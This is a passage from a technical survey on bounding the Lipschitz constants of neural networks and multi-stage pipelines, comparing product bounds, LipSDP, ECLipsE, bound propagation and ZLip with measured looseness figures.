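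By the same argument, no such method can return less than the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. The network's true Lipschitz constant can be smaller than this norm. In the dead-neuron example, the norm is one million and the true constant is 0. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, nevertheless call the norm a naive lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Their semidefinite method, LipSDP, gave bounds close to the norm for networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They concluded that the true constants were also close to the norm, but the true constants could have been smaller.

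### Rescaled and ill-conditioned weights

For any positive α, ReLU(αx) = α · ReLU(x). We can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weights by 1,000 without changing what the network computes, but the product bound can change a great deal. Suppose each of two hidden neurons receives its own input with weight 1 and sends its own output with weight 1. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. If we rescale the first neuron, the first matrix still has a norm of 1 because the second neuron's incoming weight is still 1, but the norm of the second matrix rises to 1,000, and so does the bound.

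Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds. In the opening example, for instance, a ReLU layer between diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) computes the same function as a ReLU layer alone, and undoing the rescaling reduces the bound from 100 to 1.

Some semidefinite methods avoid this problem. Such rescaling does not affect the version of LipSDP with one adjustable variable per neuron, but it does affect the faster version with one variable per layer. Kuang and colleagues also searched for the scales that minimise the product bound of a trained network, which tightened the bound with little computation.

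The fourth cause is ill-conditioning. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one, and measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. Kuang and colleagues consider a chain of square matrices, with no activation functions, whose product is the identity. The chain's true Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, but they prove that the product bound equals 1 only if every matrix has a condition number of 1.

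When the second of two matrices undoes the first, the product bound is too large by a factor equal to the first matrix's condition number, which is its largest stretch factor divided by its smallest. This is because the second matrix's largest stretch factor is one divided by the first's smallest. In the opening example, each matrix has a condition number of 10/0.1 = 100, so the bound is 100 times too large. A network with more parameters than it needs can often represent nearly the same function with better-conditioned matrices, so penalizing the product bound during training can tighten it.

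### Losses between separately trained networks

A pipeline's bound can be loose because of the bounds for individual stages and because of how they are combined. In the invented pipeline, the stages have exact constants of 4, 6 and 3, whose product is 72, but the true constant is 5, so the product is 14.4 times too large. Suppose the bound for each stage were also 40 times too large, roughly what Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated for their ordinary network. The pipeline's bound would then be 40³ · 14.4, or about 920,000, times too large. For a margin of 2, the certified radius would be about 0.0000003, compared with 0.28 using the true constant. Computing every stage's constant exactly would remove the factor of 40³ but not the factor of 14.4.

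There are several reasons to expect the bound to lose much of its tightness between stages, but the studies discussed here measure single networks, so we can only infer from them how large this loss is in real pipelines.

First, a stage's global constant covers inputs that the previous stage never produces. Kuang and colleagues construct a neuron whose slope is a million when the previous neuron's value is within a chosen band and zero otherwise. Suppose a classifier contains such a neuron with a band from 2 to 3, but the generator before it only produces values from 0 to 1. The steep part never affects the pipeline, yet it can dominate the classifier's global constant.

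The generator also limits the directions in which an image can change. A generator that turns 128 latent numbers into a 256-by-256 colour image sets 196,608 values, but a small change to the latent numbers can move the image in at most 128 independent directions. If the classifier's steepest direction were random, about 1/39 of its length would lie within those directions. The overlap is probably larger in real networks, because generators and classifiers both learn from natural images.

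Second, when the stages are trained separately, their most sensitive directions would align exactly only by coincidence. An encoder trained to match images with captions may stretch some directions of its embedding strongly, and a generator trained later may be most sensitive to others. Two random directions in a 512-entry embedding typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude. Less steep directions also carry changes forward, so this does not mean that the bound is 25 times too large.

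Third, the entries of an embedding may have very different scales. If one entry varies widely and another hardly varies, a later stage that uses both may learn small weights for the first and large weights for the second. The encoder would then resemble diag(10, 0.1) and the generator diag(0.1, 10), as in the opening example. Only unequal scales matter, because multiplying the whole embedding by 10 and having the generator divide by 10 would leave the product bound unchanged.

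This last loss is partly avoidable. We can divide each entry of the embedding by a chosen scale and multiply it by the same scale before it enters the generator. The pipeline still computes the same function, but we can include the division in the encoder's bound and the multiplication in the generator's. With scales of 10 and 0.1, both stages in the example have a constant of 1.

### Measured looseness

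Measuring the looseness exactly requires the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux closely approximated it by training small ReLU networks with only two inputs, so that they could search a fine grid of points for the steepest slope. The product bound was 5 times this slope for a network with 4 layers, 19 times for 5, 45 times for 7 and about 1,130 times for 10. From the shallowest network to the deepest, the steepest slope rose from 6.56 to 17.1, while the product bound rose almost 600-fold.

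A grid search is impossible for images, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Researchers therefore compare the bound with the steepest slope they can find, or with a tighter upper bound.

In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, Bose (2022) calculated slopes for pairs of test images by dividing the distance between their outputs by the distance between the images. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the largest slope was 18.91. The product bound was 107 times this value, and a bound from semidefinite programming was 40 times it, with both ratios rounded down. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the product bound was 325 times the largest observed slope.

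*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) compares the product bound with the bound from its own algorithm, which bounds every entry of the Jacobian within a region. As the region grows, the algorithm's bound levels off at a value that holds globally, which was still orders of magnitude below the product bound. Kuang and colleagues cite a looseness of about 10² from a 2018 figure by Zhang and co-workers, which is probably this comparison, and a looseness above 10²⁰ from Fazlyab and colleagues.

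| Source and network | Norm | Product bound compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaman and Virmaux, 10 layers, two inputs | ℓ2 | steepest slope on a fine grid | 1,130 |
| Scaman and Virmaux, 10-layer convolutional network, MNIST | ℓ2 | steepest slope found by a random search | 42,000 |
| Bose, fully connected network, MNIST | ℓ2 | steepest slope between test images | 107 |
| Bose, convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | steepest slope between test images | 325 |
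| Zhang and colleagues, 5 to 10 layers, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | tighter upper bound | about 10² |
| Fazlyab and colleagues, 100 layers, random weights | ℓ2 | estimates from a plot of bounds | above 10²⁰ |

The figure of 10²⁰ comes from an untrained network with random weights, which Fazlyab and colleagues used to test how well their method scales, so it is not evidence that trained networks have bounds this loose. Losing a factor of only about 1.6 per layer is enough to reach 10²⁰ over a hundred layers.

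An observed slope is a lower bound on the true constant, so dividing the product of the constants by it overstates the looseness by an unknown amount. The error can be large even for small networks. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, a random search called simulated annealing found a steepest slope of only 5.77, about a third of the 17.1 that the grid search found. With that slope, the looseness would have appeared to be 3,300 instead of 1,130. The ratio of 42,000 for the MNIST network relies on the same kind of search, and Scaman and Virmaux caution that its lower bound is probably too low.

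Bose's ratios depend heavily on the choice of image pairs. In another run on CIFAR-10, the product bound was almost the same, at 727 instead of 733, but the largest observed slope was 19.28 instead of 2.25, so the ratio fell from 325 to about 38. The largest slope leveled off as the sample grew, and Bose took this as a sign that it was approaching the true constant. But it may only have been approaching the largest slope between pairs of test images, which can be much smaller than the true constant.

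The slope between two images averages the rate of change along the line between them, so a short steep section has little effect. If a score rises by 1 within a distance of 0.01 and is flat elsewhere, its slope within the rise is 100, but the slope between two images 10 apart on either side of the rise is only 0.1. Measuring the Jacobian at individual points avoids this averaging. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) does this at points from the data to obtain a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This method can still miss steep points that are not in the sample.

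The comparison by Zhang and colleagues has the opposite error. Their reference value is itself an upper bound, so their ratio can understate how loose the product bound is. These studies show that the product bound is often far too large for ordinary image classifiers, but the ratio is close to the true looseness only for the networks with two inputs.

### A large bound is not evidence of fragility

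A network with a product bound of ten million is not necessarily easy to fool. Two networks that compute the same function have the same adversarial examples, but by the rescaling theorem, one can have a product bound of 10 and the other a bound of ten million. In the dead-neuron example, the bound is one million even though changing the input never changes the output.

Upper bounds can also mislead when they are used to compare models. Fazlyab and colleagues trained ReLU networks and leaky ReLU networks, whose activation function shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, to the same accuracy on MNIST. They concluded from upper bounds that the leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz constants, but a higher upper bound may only mean that the method is looser for that kind of network.

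A small observed slope is equally weak evidence that a network is stable. Bose concluded from slopes of 2.25 and 18.91 that convolutional networks have much lower constants than fully connected networks of similar size. A convolutional network later showed a slope of 19.28, which removes most of the support for that conclusion, and the two networks were also trained on different images.

A large observed slope proves that the scores change quickly somewhere, which limits how much a better algorithm could lower the global constant. If a network has a slope of 100 anywhere, no valid global constant can be below 100, so for a margin of 2 the theorem cannot certify a radius above about 0.014. A local constant might still certify a larger radius if the steep point is far from the image.

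A network's scores can have a steep slope without its decision changing, since the margin may be large or the scores of the competing classes may rise together. An adversarial example is direct evidence that the decision changes. Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of about 36 million for AlexNet and left open whether the true constant was near it. The evidence that AlexNet is fragile comes from slightly altered photographs that it labelled as ostriches.

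## How close to the true constant can an algorithm get?

Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, even if the network has only one hidden layer. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that approximating the constant is also hard.

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can bound the true constant to within a fixed factor for every network, though particular networks may still be easy. The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's yes-or-no variables makes it true. For every formula, we can build a ReLU network of moderate size whose output is positive only near settings that make the formula true, and zero everywhere else. If there is no such setting, the output never changes and the network's constant is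 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm whose answer was always within a fixed factor of the true constant, even a factor of a million, would return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the NP-complete problem.

### Exact methods

A ReLU network is linear on any region where the same neurons are active. Its Jacobian there is the product of the weight matrices, with the rows for inactive neurons set to zero. The true Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of these Jacobians over the activation patterns that some input produces. Checking every pattern is impractical because a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

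Jordan and Dimakis instead used mixed-integer programming, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron. The solver discards a whole group of patterns once it can prove that none of them has a steeper slope than the best one so far. This can save a lot of computation, but Kuang and colleagues still class the exact methods as exponential-time algorithms. They also note that an algorithm can calculate the local constant to any accuracy in polynomial time if the ball is small enough. Few neurons can switch on or off within such a ball, so there are few possible patterns.

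### From slopes to a semidefinite program

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, settles for an upper bound that a convex solver can find. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two neurons:

f(x) = σ(μx) − σ(λx), with μ > λ > 0.

If we know only that the slope of σ lies between −1 and 1, the two terms might push the output in the same direction, and the best bound is μ + λ. If σ never decreases, its slope lies between 0 and 1, and the second term can only offset the first. In the worst case the second term is flat where the first is steepest, so the bound falls to μ. For μ = 3 and λ = 2, the bound falls from 5 to 3, while the product of the two spectral norms is √13 · √2, or about 5.1.

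LipSDP makes this argument for a whole network at once. It starts from the slope restriction. Take two inputs to the network, and let Δv and Δz be the differences they cause in one neuron's input and output. If the activation function's slope lies between α and β, then Δz lies between αΔv and βΔv, which means that

(Δz − αΔv)(Δz − βΔv) ≤ 0.

For ReLU, with α = 0 and β = 1, this becomes Δz·Δv − Δz² ≥ 0. The proof uses no other property of the activation function.

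Now consider a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁. The hidden neurons' inputs change by Δv = W₀Δx and the network's output by W₁Δz. We want the smallest ρ for which ‖W₁Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², since √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. To use the slope inequalities, we give each neuron a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 and require that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δz‖² − 2 Σ tᵢ(Δzᵢ·Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ²) ≥ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz. The sum is never negative for changes that the network can produce, so the bound follows.

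The left side is a quadratic expression in the entries of Δx and Δz. It is non-negative for all of them exactly when the matrix

```
[  ρI        −W₀ᵀT      ]
[ −TW₀     2T − W₁ᵀW₁   ]
```

is positive semidefinite, where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The matrix depends linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, and a solver can find its global minimum.

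In the example with μ = 3 and λ = 2, the multipliers 1 and 1.5 prove the bound of 3. With these values,

9Δx² − Δf² = (3Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + Δz₂² + 2(3Δx·Δz₁ − Δz₁²) + 3(2Δx·Δz₂ − Δz₂²).

The squares cannot be negative, and the slope inequalities ensure that the other two terms aren't either, so Δf is at most 3 times Δx. If σ is ReLU, the true constant is only 1, because f(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. LipSDP ignores the biases, so its bound must also hold for ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10), which has the same weights and a true constant of 3. LipSDP therefore cannot give a bound below 3.

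Each additional layer adds its own inequalities and multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, and the faster LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. With one hidden layer, setting every multiplier to the square of W₁'s spectral norm proves the product bound, so neither version can give a looser bound than the product.

The bound also depends on the slope limits used for the activation function. Fazlyab and colleagues use a range of 0 to 1 for the sigmoid's slope, but its true maximum is 1/4. Using 1/4 instead divides the bound by 4 for each sigmoid layer, or by 1,024 over five layers.

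### The error in the full-matrix version

The original paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which has a multiplier for every pair of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate version. Its extra inequalities rely on the assumption that if two neurons' inputs change by the same amount, their outputs do too. This can fail even though both neurons apply the same function, because their biases can put them on different parts of it.

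The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. When x goes from 0 to 1, both neurons' inputs rise by 1. The first neuron's output also rises by 1, but the second's stays at 0. The pairwise inequality would require 0 ≥ 1. If we use it anyway, any positive ρ is feasible in the semidefinite program, so the supposed upper bound can be as close to 0 as we like.

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their tightest version gave bounds almost equal to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. That norm is also 0 in this example, so the agreement does not show that the bounds were accurate or even valid. The error does not affect LipSDP-Neuron, which they used for their MNIST comparisons. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) state LipSDP with only diagonal multiplier matrices, which excludes the faulty inequalities.

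### One layer at a time

The size of the semidefinite program limits LipSDP. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds to bound a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. For deep networks, they split the network into blocks, ran LipSDP on each block and multiplied the resulting bounds. With blocks of 5 layers, they bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, but multiplying the bounds treats the worst directions of neighbouring blocks as if they line up.

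*ECLipsE* (2024) avoids these multiplications. In the large LipSDP matrix, only neighbouring layers share nonzero blocks, so we can check whether it is positive definite one layer at a time, much as Gaussian elimination removes one variable at a time. Starting from the identity matrix M₀, each layer computes

Mᵢ = Tᵢ − ¼ TᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀTᵢ

and passes it to the next. (This is the form for slopes between 0 and 1.) After the last activation layer, the bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WMᵢ⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the final weight matrix.

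If the input changes by Δx, the change Δz after layer i satisfies ΔzᵀMᵢΔz ≤ ‖Δx‖². The matrix Mᵢ therefore defines an ellipsoid that contains every Δz an input change of length 1 can cause. The product bound passes on only the radius of a ball large enough to hold this ellipsoid.

In the earlier example of a ReLU layer between diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the ellipsoid after the ReLU layer extends 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. The next matrix shrinks the long direction and stretches the short one, so the bound is 1, which is exact. The product bound of 100 comes from replacing the ellipsoid with a ball of radius 10.

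Splitting the matrix condition does not loosen the bound, but choosing the multipliers separately does. ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers using only the layers processed so far and the next weight matrix, and cannot revise them later. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it from a formula, without a solver. In the example above, ECLipsE-Fast would give a bound of about 71.

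Xu and Sivaranjani compared these methods on random ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. The largest one on which they could run LipSDP without splitting had 25 layers of 60 neurons, and its product bound was 106,596:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | 417 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 30.6 | 186 s |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 | 44 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s |

Even the formula that took a twentieth of a second to compute gave a bound almost 400 times smaller than the product bound. ECLipsE took about a tenth as long as LipSDP-Neuron, and its bound was about four times larger.

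LipSDP's running time appears to grow more slowly with depth than the exponential rate Xu and Sivaranjani describe. In their measurements with 60 neurons per layer, doubling the depth from 10 to 20 layers multiplied LipSDP-Neuron's time by 7.6, which is close to cubic growth. ECLipsE's time rose by a factor of 2.4, so its speed advantage still widens with depth.

Fazlyab and colleagues also ran SeqLip, a method by Scaman and Virmaux that works through each pair of neighbouring layers. SeqLip finished within ten minutes only for networks with 10 neurons per layer. At 25 layers, it gave 2,206, while LipSDP-Neuron gave 26. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that SeqLip's greedy search can also return a value below the true constant, so it cannot support a certificate.

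### Narrowing the slopes inside a ball

These bounds hold for every input. ECLipsE-Gen-Local calculates a bound for a ball around one input, where many neurons stay either on or off throughout.

The algorithm runs the network at the centre of the ball to find each neuron's input there, then uses M to bound how far that input can move. If w is the row of weights leading into a neuron, its input changes by at most √(wM⁻¹wᵀ) times the distance from the centre. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 2 at the centre and this factor is 5. In a ball of radius 0.1, the input stays between 1.5 and 2.5, so the slope is 1. In a ball of radius 1, the input could range from −3 to 7, and the slope could be anything from 0 to 1.

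The algorithm uses the narrower slope ranges in the next layer's problem, which gives a smaller ellipsoid and narrower ranges in later layers. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear, and the algorithm multiplies its matrices. The biases now matter because they help determine the value at the centre.

The algorithm has three variants. The most accurate, Acc, has a multiplier for every neuron. Fast has one per layer, and CF replaces the solver with a formula. On the 25-layer network above, with a ball of radius 1, Acc gave a bound of 0.002, Fast gave 26.9 and CF gave 206.

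Xu and Sivaranjani then varied the ball's radius on three random networks with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU activations. Acc gave these bounds:

| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1,800,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 940,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 85,000 | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
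| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.00032 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Slope at the centre* | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Product bound* | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

The slope at the centre is a lower bound on the local constant. On the smallest ball, the upper and lower bounds agree to the digits shown, so the algorithm has found the true local constant to that precision. On the 30-layer network, shrinking the radius from 0.2 to 0.04 reduces the upper bound by a factor of about nine million. Once the early neurons have fixed slopes, the later intervals also shrink, layer by layer.

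Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never worsen the best bound from the full semidefinite program, but their proof does not cover choosing the multipliers layer by layer. On the 30-layer network, the bound rises slightly when the radius shrinks from 0.008 to 0.0016, although the true constant cannot rise. On a random network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, Acc gave 35.0 for a ball of radius 1, while the original ECLipsE gave 28.3 for all inputs. A bound for all inputs also holds within the ball, so we can keep the smaller of the two.

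Trained networks benefit less. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, one with a penalty on large Jacobians. For the classifier trained without the penalty, the Fast variant's bound fell from 78.7 at radius 0.5 to between 14.6 and 21.1 at radius 1/256, depending on the image.

Certified radii were calculated for 20 images using the penalised classifier. A certificate from a local constant holds only inside the ball where that constant was computed, so eight ball radii were tried and the best result was kept for each image. A ball radius of 1/64 worked best for 13 of the 20. The average certified radius was 0.0122, which is 6.1 times the 0.0020 obtained from the product bound. Most of that gain came without local information. At a ball radius of 0.5, the bound was 59.96 for every image, which suggests that the ball had no effect, yet this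 bound was still 3.9 times tighter than the product bound of 236.

The certified radii still appear far smaller than the perturbations the classifier withstands. When Xu and Sivaranjani attacked it with changes of up to 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius, the failure rate on the test set was only 4.25%. A stronger attack might find more failures.

### A whole pipeline as one network

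If the encoder, generator and classifier are chains of suitable layers, we could apply these methods to the whole pipeline as one long network instead of multiplying the stage constants. The encoder's last weight matrix and the generator's first have no activation function between them, so they merge into one matrix. Fixed rescaling between the stages merges in the same way. The generator's calculation then starts from the encoder's ellipsoid instead of a ball.

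Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments give an idea of how much this could gain. On random networks with 60 neurons per layer, they ran LipSDP-Neuron on blocks of 10 layers and multiplied the results. They also ran GLipSDP, a related method that treats the network as a whole and that matched LipSDP-Neuron to three decimal places on all 20 of their smaller networks. The multiplied bound was 2.2 times the GLipSDP bound for three blocks and 8.8 times for seven, which is a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 per join.

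A pipeline of three stages has two joins, so at this rate multiplying the stage constants would loosen the bound by a factor of about 2.2. But the blocks in this test were parts of the same kind of random network. The bound could loosen much more for separately trained stages, as it does for the two diagonal matrices, where a single join loosens it by a factor of 100.

Memory is the main obstacle to a joint calculation. For a 512-entry embedding, M has about 262,000 entries. For a 256-by-256 colour image, it has 196,608² entries, which take up about 309 gigabytes in double precision. One compromise is to pass the ellipsoid from the encoder to the generator, compute a single constant for both, and multiply it by the classifier's constant. Multiplication then loosens the bound only where the generator's image enters the classifier.

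The theory also covers only some types of layer. *ECLipsE* can handle a convolution only by writing it out as a large, ordinary weight matrix, and both it and its local successor leave residual connections to future work. Normalisation and attention combine many values at once, so a slope range for each neuron does not describe them.

The local version also helps with pipelines because a single calculation carries the ranges through all the stages, with no need to check separately that each stage's bound covers the previous stage's outputs. Xu and Sivaranjani can also restrict the calculation to chosen layers, inputs and outputs, for example to find how strongly one entry of an embedding affects one class score.

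### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Local bounds can also be computed from intervals instead of ellipsoids. Bound propagation gives each input value a range and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. These ranges limit each neuron's slope, and the slope limits and weights together bound every entry of the Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues' RecurJac algorithm works this way. Kuang and colleagues also cite a 2022 method by Shi and colleagues that bounds local Lipschitz constants in the ℓ∞ norm.

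Let f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) for inputs between −1 and 1. Each neuron may be on or off, so the first term has a slope between 0 and 3 and the second has a slope between −2 and 0. The total slope lies between −2 and 3, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 3, the same as LipSDP's.

Branch and bound tightens this bound by dividing the region. For inputs from −1 to 0, both neurons are off and the slope is 0. For inputs from 0 to 1, both are on and the slope is 3 − 2 = 1. The larger slope, 1, is the true constant. In general, the algorithm keeps dividing the part with the largest bound, either by cutting its input range or by treating a neuron's on and off states separately. It can stop at any time with a valid bound. Kuang and colleagues list a 2025 branch-and-bound method by Shi and co-workers among those that compute the constant exactly given enough time.

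The running time can be enormous. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel MNIST image just once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. Algorithms divide only where it seems to help most, but thousands of neurons may be on for some inputs in a large region and off for others.

Interval arithmetic also discards the dependencies between values. If two neurons both output x + 1 for inputs from −1 to 1, each has a range from 0 to 2. Their difference is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 2. The next layer's ranges are computed from this wider one, so they widen too. On a large region, almost every ReLU neuron may end up with a slope range from 0 to 1, which is true of any ReLU and so adds no information.

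### Three bounds for one MNIST classifier

Kuang and colleagues compared the product bound, an improved product bound and ECLipsE on one 3-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on MNIST. The last column of the table shows the certified radius each bound would give for a margin of 2.

| Bound | Value | Time | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 26.78 | – | 0.053 |
| Product after optimal rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s | 0.064 |
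| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | 0.079 |

For the second bound, a standard optimiser chose a factor for rescaling each neuron's weights. This rescaling does not change what a ReLU network computes. The bound also holds for other activation functions with slopes between −1 and 1, even though rescaling would change what those networks compute, because the activation slopes form a diagonal matrix in the Jacobian and the scaling factors on either side of it cancel.

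Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues found that the difference almost disappears in other cases, such as when they train the network with an adaptive optimiser. They did not run LipSDP on this network but expected it to take several times longer than ECLipsE.

ECLipsE made the certified radius about 50% larger here, but on the random 25-layer network it reduced the product bound by a factor of about 3,100. A shallow network has fewer layers at which the product bound can lose accuracy. The comparison does not include a lower bound, so it is unknown how loose the value of 17.88 still is. A search for the steepest gradient would provide one. Luo and colleagues use such a search to check their constants for activation functions.

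### The size of the networks

For each method, the table below gives the largest network in the tests discussed here. It leaves out exact methods because the size of network they can handle depends mostly on how many neurons can switch between active and inactive within the region.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | upper bound for all inputs | one spectral norm per layer | AlexNet |
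| Rescaled product | upper bound for all inputs | 31 s | 3 layers, width 100 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | upper bound for all inputs | roughly cubic in depth; 735 s | 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons |
| LipSDP-Neuron in blocks | upper bound for all inputs | 708 s | 500 layers of 100 neurons |
| ECLipsE | upper bound for all inputs | roughly linear in depth; 771 s | 70 layers of 120 neurons |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | upper bound within a ball | roughly linear in depth; 1,431 s | 70 layers of 120 neurons |
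| Bound propagation (RecurJac) | upper bound within a region | polynomial | 10 layers |

The image encoders of multimodal models are far larger. ViT-L/14, a widely reused CLIP encoder, divides a 224-by-224 image into 256 patches and processes them, along with one summary vector, in 24 blocks. Each block applies 4,096 activation units to each of the 257 vectors, or about 25 million units in total across the blocks. That is about 3,000 times as many as the largest network for ECLipsE has, and 500 times as many as the 500-layer network that Fazlyab and colleagues split into blocks. For a single block of the encoder, M would have about 1.1 trillion entries and fill nearly 9 terabytes. Several newer multimodal models use even larger encoders.

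## How are generators bounded, and what do the bounds show?

A generator turns a short latent vector into pixel values. One that produces 32-by-32 colour images may have 20 or 100 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Many algorithms for Lipschitz bounds are designed for a single output, such as the difference between two class scores. We could run such an algorithm for every pixel and add the results, but the sum would be exact only if all the pixels changed fastest at the same latent vector and in the same direction.

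The bound also depends on which region of latent space it covers. Users usually draw latent vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, and nearly all such vectors with 100 entries have a length close to 10. A steep slope at a latent vector of length 1,000 would raise the generator's global constant without affecting the images people generate. If an encoder supplies the latent vector, the bound needs to cover only the small region that the encoder's perturbed output can reach.

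### The largest vector–Jacobian product

*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) bounds the local Lipschitz constant in a box around one latent vector. Its method, ZLip, measures latent changes in the ℓ∞ norm and image changes in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all pixel values.

Suppose we multiply each pixel value by a weight between −1 and 1 and add up the results. If u is the vector of weights and J is the generator's Jacobian, the gradient of this sum is the vector–Jacobian product Jᵀu. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is the fastest rate at which the sum can change as the latent vector moves. If the weight is 1 for every pixel that gets brighter and −1 for every pixel that gets darker, the change in the sum equals the ℓ1 change in the image. The local Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest ℓ1 norm of Jᵀu over all latent vectors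 in the box and all permitted weights.

These norms can be combined with ℓ2 bounds for the encoder and the classifier without conversion factors. However, the ℓ1 change can be up to √3072 (about 55) times the ℓ2 change, so the resulting certificate may be much smaller than necessary.

### Zonotopes forward and backward

Backpropagation computes Jᵀu for one latent vector and one u, using a forward pass through the network and then a backward pass. ZLip does the same calculation for sets of vectors, which it represents as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Ey, where c is its centre, E is a matrix, and each entry of y ranges from −1 to 1.

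Two neurons can share an entry of y, so a zonotope preserves dependencies that interval arithmetic discards. In the earlier example of two neurons that both output x + 1, a zonotope represents both as 1 + y, so their difference is exactly 0. Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms c and E exactly.

ReLU adds error when a neuron's input could be either positive or negative. If the input v ranges from −1 to 3, the output lies within 0.375 of the line 0.75v + 0.375. ZLip replaces the neuron's output with this line plus a new, independent error of up to 0.375, which adds a column to E. Jordan and Dimakis prove that no line has a smaller maximum error, and they derive similar lines for sigmoid and tanh.

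The forward pass gives a range for every neuron's input and therefore for its slope. The backward pass starts with the box of all permitted weights u, multiplies it by the transposed weight matrices, and multiplies each entry by the matching neuron's slope. For example, if an entry lies between −2 and 2 and the slope between 0 and 1, the product is within 1 of half the entry. ZLip lets the slopes vary independently, so its result also covers combinations of slopes that no latent vector produces.

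The last step is to find the largest ℓ1 norm in the final zonotope. Jordan and Dimakis show that this is NP-hard and equivalent to a matrix problem called the Grothendieck problem. A semidefinite relaxation overestimates the answer by a factor of less than 1.783 but can be slow, so they use a linear-programming relaxation, which replaces each absolute value with a straight line above it. For a value t between −1 and 3, the line is 0.5t + 1.5. The sum of these lines is a linear function, and a formula gives its maximum over a zonotope in time proportional to the number of entries in E.

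For generators, this relaxation gives the same answer as enclosing the zonotope in the smallest box. The permitted weights are symmetric around zero, and each backward step preserves that symmetry, so every entry ranges from some −a to a. The line above |t| is then flat at a, and the relaxation adds up the largest absolute values of the entries. For example, if the final zonotope consists of the points (y₁ + y₂, y₁ − y₂), each entry can reach 2 and the bound is 4. But the entries cannot reach 2 at the same time, and the true maximum of the sum of their absolute values is 2.

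### Tests on small networks and image generators

Jordan and Dimakis first tested ZLip on classifiers with two inputs, where they could also run a mixed-integer solver with a limit of two minutes. They compared it with Fast-Lip, an earlier method that uses intervals in both passes. For a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, the average bounds were:

| Radius of the input box | Mixed-integer solver | ZLip | Fast-Lip |
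|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 262 | 298 | 2,820 |
| 0.1 | 455 | 617 | 12,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,510 | 3,700 | 24,600 |
| 1 | 6,490 | 5,810 | 31,000 |

On small boxes, ZLip came within about 14% to 36% of the solver's value. At radius 1, the solver often ran out of time, so its bound was loose. An estimate from sampled slopes at that radius was only 904, which suggests that most of ZLip's bound of 5,810 is looseness too.

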